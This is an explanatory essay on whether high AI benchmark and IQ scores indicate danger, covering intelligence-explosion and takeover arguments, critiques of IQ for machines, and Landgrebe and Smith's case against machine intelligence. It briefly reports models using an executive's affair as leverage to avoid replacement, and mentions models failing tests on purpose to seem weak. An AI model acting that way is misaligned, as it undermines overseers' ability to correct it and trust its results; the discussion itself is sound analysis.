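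Test scores were especially poor at showing how fast the change would come. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 8.6 points, while the share of completed projects more than doubled. One likely reason is that a project fails if any important part of it fails. Suppose a typical project has 20 steps, all of which have to go right. A model that gets each step right 83% of the time will finish about 2% of projects. At 92% it will finish about 19%, and at 96% about 44%. A test of short, separate questions would show steady improvement from 83 to 96, without showing when the model became able to do the job.

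## Why might a high score be a sign of danger?

Scores are a poor guide to when an AI system will be able to do a given job, but people who find high scores alarming are usually more worried that machines will become more intelligent than we are, and that the more intelligent side tends to get its way. This worry is much older than AI test scores. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

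The argument has four steps:

1. A high score on intelligence tests is evidence of high general intelligence.
2. General intelligence gave people their power over other animals.
3. Machines may come to have far more general intelligence than people.
4. A far more intelligent system whose goals differ from ours could therefore prevail over us.

The best-known versions of the argument leave out the claim about test scores. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, describes a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". People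 often quote that sentence without its final condition, that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* prints the sentence in full. Good also thought that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine soon.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares our possible future with the position of gorillas. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but people have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines became more intelligent than people, our fate would depend on them in the same way. Bostrom does not treat this as certain. He concludes that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, according to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his reasoning.

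### An IQ of 1,000

In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) write, "At an IQ of 200, we remain competitors. At 1000, we become invisible." They equate an IQ of 1,000 with a million times human problem-solving capacity, which would leave people with 0.0001% of the total. They think that if machines caused human extinction, they would do so without malice, treating people as a negligible factor in some larger plan.

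These numbers have no meaning on the IQ scale, because no test publisher could find people to norm such scores. An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 76 billion would score that high, and only about 8 billion people are alive. An IQ of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1 person in 10<sup>784</sup>.

The inference from an IQ of 1,000 to a millionfold capacity has no basis either, because an IQ score is only a rank. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus compares IQ to the Mohs scale for minerals, on which diamond is one step above corundum but about four times as hard. The figure of 0.0001% is one divided by a million, so it adds no further support.

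El Louadi and Ben Romdhane concede that IQ leaves out much of human intelligence and that nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion. Their worry about a vast gap in ability doesn't depend on IQ scores. Bostrom had already warned against using such scores. In *Superintelligence* he imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455. He says we would have no idea what it could do, and that it might be a set of special-purpose programs that solve test questions and little else.

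### Skill at finding means to ends

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is quite different from what an IQ test measures. Given a goal, an agent that is intelligent in this sense finds actions that are likely to achieve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, similarly divide intelligence into predicting events and steering them.

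Researchers can measure prediction directly. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the standard method, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster loses one point for giving the true outcome a probability of 1/2, and three points for 1/8.

A matrix puzzle tests only a small part of this skill. The test-taker receives the goal, all the relevant information and six possible answers, one of which is right. An agent pursuing a goal in the world has to gather its own information, break the goal into smaller ones, predict how other people will respond and change the plan when it fails. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are closer to this, and GPT-5.6 did very badly at them despite its very high IQ score. The test setup was probably part of the reason,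 but the mismatch still undermines the first step of the argument, at least as a general rule.

### Ranking minds on one line

Calling a machine "more intelligent than people" means ranking very different minds. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, which places specialised programs at the bottom, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They define intelligence, much as Bostrom does, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. Intelligence becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens, but there are countless possible goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each one counts.

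The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on the verbal part of the Wechsler scale and 81 on the perceptual part. Suppose a person scores 110 on both. The model ranks above the person only if the verbal part gets more than about 45% of the weight. With equal weights the model averages 113, but with 40% of the weight on the verbal part it averages about 107.

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to settle the weights mathematically. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

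Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. As Notes from the Circus recounts, Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that choosing a different computer can change how the same agents rank. With some computers, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Such a computer would have to be contrived, so the proof doesn't make every ranking equally unreasonable. But it does show that even the most careful attempt at a universal scale depends on a choice of computer that mathematics doesn't determine.

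Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They therefore conclude that an IQ score can't justify claims about abilities beyond the kind of task tested, because the link between the tests and wider ability holds, at best, in humans. They also conclude that a ridiculous mistake can't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Image-recognition programs, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see, much as people fall for optical illusions without being thought stupid. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people don't notice.

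These conclusions apply to any single test or mistake, but a wide range of results is better evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, but models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated.

Intelligence has many dimensions, but a system that does better than a person at every task that matters in some contest comes out ahead however those tasks are weighted. The weighting matters only when each side is better at something. The writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in The New Atlantis, is therefore wrong to conclude from intelligence's many dimensions that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept."

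A strange mix of strengths and weaknesses doesn't make a system safe either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard. A system could be far better than people at a few important things while failing at tasks a child finds easy.

### Intelligence as a rough composite

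In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander defends talk of greater and lesser intelligence by comparing intelligence with physical strength. The claim that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother sums up many smaller claims about boxing, lifting weights and gripping things, which tend to be true or false together. It doesn't require a single substance called strength. The word "stronger" is still useful even if there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because each might win at different things.

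Alexander cites a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and one of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's left and right hands. By this standard, intelligence is almost as coherent a concept as strength. He expects the same to hold for AI, because larger models with more training data have improved at many tasks at once.

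*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* objects that human abilities are correlated largely because human brains share a design. Nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory, language and control of their body, but an AI system may have any of these without the others. One answer in the discussion of the paper is that computing power and data could raise all of an AI system's abilities at once, as g does for people. The correlations among benchmarks fit that answer, though perhaps less well since developers began to specialise their models.

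Alexander's defence is convincing for large differences. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-2 in the way that Tyson is stronger than the grandmother. Comparing AI systems with people is often more like comparing Tyson with Schwarzenegger. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence is not a simple quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power, but they still think there are levels AI has not reached.

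### How far could machines exceed us?

An intelligence explosion is a coherent idea even if intelligence is only a rough composite. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only someone strong can open it and become stronger still. An AI system good enough at designing chips or training methods could likewise help build a better system. He adds that this shows only that an explosion makes sense, not that one will happen.

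Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that each generation of machines designs the next, and that each gain is r times the previous one. The total gain after n generations is the first gain multiplied by 1 + r + r² + … + r<sup>n−1</sup>. If r is 0.5, the total never reaches twice the first gain. If r is 1.2, the total is about 26 times the first gain after ten generations and keeps growing faster. Good's argument shows that the process could start but gives no reason to think that r is above 1.

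François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, expects intelligence to have a limit. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes him as saying it is a misconception to talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. Chollet thinks of intelligence as an efficiency, which has a best possible value, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't like height but thinks the rest of Chollet's argument is mostly wrong.

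If Chollet is right about the limit, nobody knows how close people are to it. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that people have not reached it even on puzzles chosen because people find them easy. An AI system's speed, memory and number of copies could also keep increasing after its efficiency stopped improving. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from March 2025, said there was a serious chance of AI far smarter than people within a decade, and an upper limit would not rule that out.

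### From intelligence to power

Greater intelligence is dangerous only if it brings power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues against treating the two as the same thing. If intelligence means getting what you want, he notes, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin are the most intelligent people alive. If it means handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

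The evidence on people supports part of this. In a 2007 review of long-term studies, Tarmo Strenze found that intelligence scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with later income and more than 0.5 with education. The same year, Jay Zagorsky found that among about 7,400 Americans, higher scorers earned more but were not measurably wealthier after he allowed for other differences. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their results on the army's cognitive tests. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at the equivalent of an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

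Studies of people in leading positions have found similar results. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish politicians had above-average scores on the army tests. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) found that the median head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Sweden has far more men at that level than large companies. A good score seems to help people into influential positions, but beyond a certain point, who gets them depends on other things.

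Bostrom would reply that people are too alike for these studies to settle the question. He points out that the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would look nearly identical side by side. A strong effect can be hard to see within such a narrow range. Among professional basketball players, for example, height may be a poor guide to who scores the most points, but a team of people of average height would lose every game. A correlation of 0.2 among Swedes or Americans would be little reassurance if machines came to surpass people as much as people surpass gorillas.

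The argument depends heavily on why people dominate gorillas, and individual cleverness is only part of the reason. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about objects, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities. But on social tasks, such as copying a solution they had watched, the children were right about 74% of the time, roughly twice as often as the apes. Much of our power comes from cooperation in large groups and from knowledge that people have passed on. A person alone in a forest with no tools is no match for a gorilla, and our species is around 300,000 years old but has farmed for only about 12,000. Bostrom also thinks greater intelligence mattered partly because it let people transmit culture more efficiently.

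A high test score is less alarming in one machine than in large numbers of them, though a matrix test would give the same score to one copy of a model as to ten thousand. People need years to teach what they know, and much of it is lost when they die, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in minutes. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes how a system could surpass people by thinking faster, by combining many smaller intellects, or by thinking in better ways. Ten thousand copies of a model, each working at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 years' worth of human thinking in a year, even if none of them was cleverer than an ordinary professional. The gain would be much smaller for work that can't be divided up, or that has to wait for an experiment or for construction.

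The gorilla comparison also leaves out an important difference. People can design AI systems, choose what to teach them and test them before release, but gorillas could do none of this with humans. Bostrom acknowledges this when he says that "we get to make the first move". A September 2026 essay in Notes from the Circus criticizes the comparison for depicting people as helpless without identifying the abilities that would make them so.

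Hernandez-Orallo (2017), in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, argues that domination depends more on how unequally intelligence is distributed than on how much of it there is. A system that outperformed every unaided person would be less of a threat to people who had equally capable systems, provided those systems kept acting in their interest.

### Goals

Power over people is dangerous only if whoever holds it uses it against them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An extremely capable agent might want only to count grains of sand or calculate more digits of pi. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

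Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent might not recognise such goals as pointless or wrong, because by intelligence he means only skill at predicting and planning. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future suffering on every day except Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over slight pain on the Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at predicting and planning. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a system could be very good at achieving its goals without fully understanding those facts.

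A test score therefore can't reveal a system's goals. Suppose one model is trying to help its users and another is trying to cheat them, and both are equally good at matrix puzzles. Neither has any reason to pick the wrong shape, so they get the same score. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs,

new odds = old odds × P(score | harmful goals) / P(score | harmless goals)

When the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds of harmful goals don't change. The main exception is a model that has something to gain by seeming weak. It might fail on purpose, so a low score wouldn't be reassuring either.

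Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and the two may still be related in a particular group. Joseph Schwartz and colleagues (2015) found that Finnish men with higher scores had committed fewer crimes. If human patterns carried over to machines, a high score would be mildly good news, but it would be unwise to count on that because a model's conduct depends heavily on how its developers trained it.

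Intelligence affects what an agent does with the goals it has. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi next year has a reason to keep running until then, even if it has no fear of death, and a reason to stop anyone from giving it a different goal. The more intelligent the agent, the more likely it is to notice these reasons and act on them effectively.

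Notes from the Circus points out that this argument assumes a system that already pursues a goal, and doesn't establish that any particular model has a stable one. Evidence on that has to come from what models do when their instructions conflict with other people's interests. In June 2025 Anthropic put models in fictional companies where they learned that they were about to be replaced and that an executive was having an affair. Some used the affair to try to prevent the replacement, though nobody had told them to. The researchers had deliberately left the models only a choice between failure and harm, and were unsure whether the models were protecting themselves or reasoning about the company's interests. Matrix puzzles can't provide this kind of evidence, because they never present a choice between a correct answer and someone else's interests.

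## Do intelligence measures capture only what mathematics can model?

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that mathematics rules out machines far more intelligent than people. People who fear that intelligent machines will overpower us assume that such machines are possible. Landgrebe and Smith made their case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) and defended it in October 2026 in the essay that also criticises AI benchmarks. In their view, a high test score shows that a machine has mastered a part of thought that mathematics can model, but machines will never master the parts that mathematics can't model, however high they score.

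### Logic systems and complex systems

Their argument has four steps:

1. A computer can only calculate, so it needs a mathematical model of any behaviour it is to reproduce.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, which includes the brain, the rest of the body and their surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model a complex system only in part, and not well enough to reproduce what the whole system does.
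4. No computer will therefore match human intelligence.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems. Equations can predict the behaviour of a logic system almost exactly. Its parts stay the same, and they interact in the same way wherever the system is. The planets orbiting the sun are a logic system, and so is every machine that engineers build, including a neural network. Complex systems, such as the weather, a conversation or a group of children in a playground, can gain new parts and new kinds of behaviour, as a child does when learning to swim.

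In his review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists its seven criteria for complex systems. The makeup of such systems changes, their parts play different roles, and several physical forces act on them at once. They are non-ergodic, draw energy from outside and depend on context. They are also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of such systems can be useful. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a computer's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures some of what the weather does. They expect a great deal from "narrow" AI built for particular jobs. But in 2021 they argued that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as an ant, meaning one that could move around a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. They concluded that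 we have no reason to fear superintelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith describe their position as a version of strict materialism. They think the mind is a physical process that mathematics can't adequately describe, so pointing out that brains consist of ordinary atoms doesn't answer their argument.

They can also point to failures of modeling. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped all the connections between those neurons by the time of the review, but they still couldn't model how the worm behaves.

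### A gamble with two averages

The most precise part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over time along a single history equals its average over all possible histories. In symbols,

lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X]

where X(t) is the quantity of interest at time t and E[X] is its average over all possible histories. Throwing dice is ergodic. One person who throws a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who throw once each.

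Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round. But someone who keeps playing will win about as often as they lose, and one win plus one loss multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

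The averages diverge after two rounds. Players who start with $100 end with $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The mean is $110.25, but three in four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, the mean is about $13,150 and the median is 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few of them have won enormous sums.

The gamble is non-ergodic, but mathematics models it completely. Those figures come from only two multiplication factors and a fair coin. The changes in the logarithm of wealth are even ergodic, because each round adds either ln 1.5 or ln 0.6, and the long-run average of those steps equals their expected value, about −0.053.

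Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge the difficulty but say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. They may be right, but then something more than non-ergodicity must make minds hard to model, such as the way their parts and behaviour keep changing.

### From ergodicity to the limits of learning

A machine-learning system adjusts itself to reduce its average error on a set of training examples. Landgrebe and Smith write this as

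R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

where f(x<sub>i</sub>) is the model's answer to example i, y<sub>i</sub> is the right answer and ℓ measures the error. Developers use this average to estimate R(f), the error to expect on future cases. The estimate is reliable only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples.

According to Landgrebe and Smith, non-ergodic processes violate that condition. People and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations, so no collection of past examples is a fair sample of what comes next. This causes distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. A benchmark is also a fixed sample, so a high score shows only that the model makes few errors on questions of that sort. On this view, a model could solve every matrix puzzle and still fail completely in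 a situation its training did not cover.

But non-ergodic processes can be easy to learn. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and tosses it for ever. In any single run, the share of heads settles at 90% or 10%, but the average over all possible runs is 50%, so the process is not ergodic. A learner who knows the setup can still tell which coin it is within a few tosses, since three heads in a row make the odds 729 to 1 in favour of the first coin. Learning needs regularities that carry over from the past to the future, and a process can have those without being ergodic.

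Distribution shift is a real problem, and developers worry about it too. But Landgrebe and Smith show only that a low training error doesn't guarantee success after a shift, not that the model will fail. A doctor who qualified before a new disease appeared isn't guaranteed to treat it well either. People have to test a particular model to find out how well it handles a particular shift.

The weather, one of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of a complex system, provides such a test. Rémi Lam and colleagues (2023) trained a model called GraphCast on weather records from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on 2018. It forecast up to ten days ahead and beat the leading physics-based system on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Its forecasts get worse with every extra day, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but nobody without a computer can forecast the weather nearly as well. Anyone arguing that machines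 will never match people would have to show that machines' models are worse than whatever people use, not just that they are incomplete, because people's understanding of the weather is incomplete too.

### Could a computer simulate a brain?

Two well-known results seem to contradict Landgrebe and Smith, and their October essay answers both.

In 1989, George Cybenko proved the universal approximation theorem, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. The theorem is that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε above zero, there is a neural network g, with a single layer between its input and output, such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every point x in the region. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, from what someone perceives to what they do, some network can imitate it as closely as you like.

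Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. The theorem also covers only a fixed function on a bounded region, while real environments are open and keep changing. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that a stable function from situations to intelligent responses exists.

The first point is correct and is enough to defeat the objection. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate continuous functions, and nobody expects polynomials to become intelligent. The doubt about a stable function is less convincing. People respond differently to the same words on different occasions, but a function can account for that if its input includes what happened earlier, as a language model's input includes the conversation so far.

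The other result is a conjecture by the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary one can't simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. If he is right, a computer could in principle simulate a brain, which is a finite physical system.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody has proved the conjecture, and that a proof wouldn't help. To simulate a brain in this way, you would need the equations and the exact starting state for roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, and for the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody could measure all that. They add that even a perfect simulation would only reproduce one history of one brain, and would not predict what happens in an open environment.

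The point about measurement is convincing, but it changes their claim. They now say that a complex system might well be computable once its model is known, but that the model is unobtainable "in practice". The book, as Astral Codex Ten quotes it, makes the much stronger claim that "a priori reasons of mathematics" rule out finding a solution.

Their last answer sets a standard that people don't meet. Each of us is one brain with one history, and we cope without being able to predict our surroundings in detail. An exact simulation of a good engineer's brain, with suitable connections to the outside world, could do the engineer's job.

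### Rapaport's ladder to the moon

William Rapaport is an AI researcher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. His criticism in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) centres on the difference between "there are no currently known methods for modelling complex systems" and "there cannot be any". He thinks the book asserts the second claim but supports only the first.

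In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. He derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. The book cites this result as an example of the kind of impossibility it claims, but contains no comparable proof. It mostly reviews existing methods and finds each inadequate. It also cites physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, as having ruled out the breakthrough that would be needed. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

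The book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but no known law rules out AGI the way well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion. Rapaport thinks "so difficult that it might as well be impossible" would be a fairer description of what the book shows.

Rapaport also doubts that AGI requires a full model of the brain. He compares insisting on one to insisting that the only way to the moon is by ladder, and then proving that no ladder is long enough. Balloonists stay up without tracking every atom of the gas, and he quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly although we still don't understand feathers.

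The book says, for example, that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that this is unattainable among complex systems. Rapaport answers that they only need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith used downtown San Francisco traffic as an example of a case where nobody could gather adequate training data. Waymo opened its driverless taxis in that city to the general public in June 2024. The cars use detailed maps, and remote staff can advise them when they get stuck, so they are not evidence of general intelligence. But they drive in the conditions the paper describes, without a mathematical proof of their reliability.

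Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never demanded a perfect copy of the brain. They said that nobody can model even a parrot dealing with a new situation, at any level of exactness, because mathematics can describe only regularities and our talent for mathematics has biological limits. If that is their position, Rapaport misread them, but it is also harder to defend. They have to show that every partial model is too poor to match people, which doesn't follow from the models being partial.

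Rapaport did not think the language models of 2023 were close to AGI. He agreed with Landgrebe and Smith that these models don't really understand language, and expected that progress would require combining them with programs that reason by explicit rules.

### Do people cope any better?

Landgrebe and Smith would say that people can clearly do something that models can't, because we deal with complex systems every day. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, asks what "deal with" means. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the economy and other people, we don't. We lose money on shares, elect con men, and pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion because we can't predict the weather. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, computers may be able to do that too. Landgrebe and Smith conceded that the argument Simon criticised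 was flawed but denied that it was theirs. They want to give up the idea that the brain is a computer altogether.

Simon also distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. Meteorologists can't say exactly which houses a hurricane will hit next week, but they can build a simulated storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, even if no computer model could always make the choices you would make, it may be possible to build one about as intelligent as you. Simon compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which couldn't reproduce every nuance of a human drummer but still made music.

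The distinction between logic systems and complex systems is also less clear than it looks. Simon points out that training a neural network has several of the features on Landgrebe and Smith's list. The network's internal values keep changing, and small differences can send training down different paths. Training is also non-ergodic, since a network can get stuck in one region of possible values and never reach others. A computer can run such a process even when nobody can predict the result.

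Landgrebe and Smith replied to a similar example that a computer can produce output like a complex system's without being one. That might matter for whether machines can be conscious, which they also deny, but it matters much less for whether machines can match what people do, because similar output may be enough for that.

Their argument could even make AI more worrying. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggested that it casts more doubt on AI safety than on AI. People often build things they don't fully understand, and if intelligent systems are too complex to model, nobody will be able to formally guarantee that they are safe. After setting out his objections, Simon ended his review by saying that he was still afraid.

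### Proofs that nobody had written

The October essay makes a prediction that can be checked against recent results. Landgrebe and Smith expect that tests made of fresh problems, kept out of the training data and constantly renewed, will show that machines can't become intelligent. The machines will fail, they say, because they can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process.)

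Unsolved mathematical problems test this very well, because a model's training data can't contain a proof that nobody has found. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives a timeline of AI's results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

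Navier–Stokes bears on this argument because turbulence is one of Landgrebe and Smith's favourite examples of something they say mathematics can't model. But the solution answers a question about the equations and doesn't let anyone predict the path of a turbulent river.

The most famous result came six weeks after the essay, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It says that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

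The Lean community and Mathlib, which maintains a shared library of mathematics in Lean, certified the proof the next day. According to their statement, which appears in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), experts had vetted the wording of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that the code proved that exact hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. A human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been privately circulating a 900-page draft, but it was unfinished and differed from Alpöge's proof, so a leak is an unlikely explanation.

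Taken literally, Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about missing token sequences was wrong. Their claim that matching human intelligence requires a model of the human mind also looks much weaker, because number theory at this level is as clear a case of human intelligence as any, and Claude did it without anyone first working out how a mathematician's brain works.

They could reply that a person deserves the credit. In a letter quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right place to try them. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some of Claude's advances went beyond his command of the mathematics, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard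 noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge's guidance may have been essential, but he can't have supplied steps that were beyond him.

One could also reply that the models only recombine what they have read. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) offers some support for this. In it, the mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis draws on many ideas that people had toyed with but had never managed to put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looks quite different to him at first glance. Mathematicians also make discoveries by combining old ideas, though, and the combination in the October proof was new.

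Landgrebe and Smith's best answer is that mathematics can itself be modelled. The rules of number theory never change, and a computer can check whether a proof is right. Conversations and businesses have no such fixed rules. Landgrebe and Smith could say that their prediction was about new problems from non-ergodic settings, which excludes proofs. Understanding AI raises a similar possibility, that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

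The proofs don't rule that out, so other evidence matters more here. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were new to the models, but they too have fixed rules. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are a better test because nobody has reduced that work to equations. AI systems still fail at most of the projects, but they have improved quickly in about a year.

Landgrebe and Smith were most definite about conversation. In 2021 they called it an unreachable goal to build a program that could respond as spontaneously as a person over a longer period. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with both a person and a program and then say which was which. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes isn't a long period, so this result doesn't refute the prediction, but the prediction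 looks much less certain than it did in 2021.

Matrix puzzles and most benchmarks have fixed rules and agreed answers, so Landgrebe and Smith are right that scores come mainly from the kind of task that is easiest to model. It doesn't follow that other tasks are beyond machines. If every new success counts as proof that the task was modellable all along, then "machines can do only what mathematics can model" is true whatever happens, and we can't use it to predict what machines will fail to do next. To be useful as a forecast, the theory has to specify in advance which abilities machines will never have. The new edition of the book names one, the practical know-how that people use without being aware of it. According to the October essay, no training data for this know-how could ever exist.

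## What do the tests leave out?

Landgrebe and Smith think machines will never have practical know-how. A weaker claim is that intelligence tests don't measure practical know-how or several other abilities that people rely on. This could be true even if engineers can eventually build all of those abilities into machines, and it would limit what we can infer from a high score today.

Under the weaker claim, current machines may or may not have the abilities that the tests leave out. Similarly, a written driving test doesn't measure steering, so a person who passes it may steer well or badly.

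### Klainerman's case

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician, argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that standard IQ tests miss some of our most important capacities, including choosing worthwhile goals, working steadily towards them, and judging when to persist, change direction or give up. On an IQ test, the examiner has already made these decisions. Test-takers don't have to ask whether a matrix puzzle is worth solving, and every puzzle has a solution.

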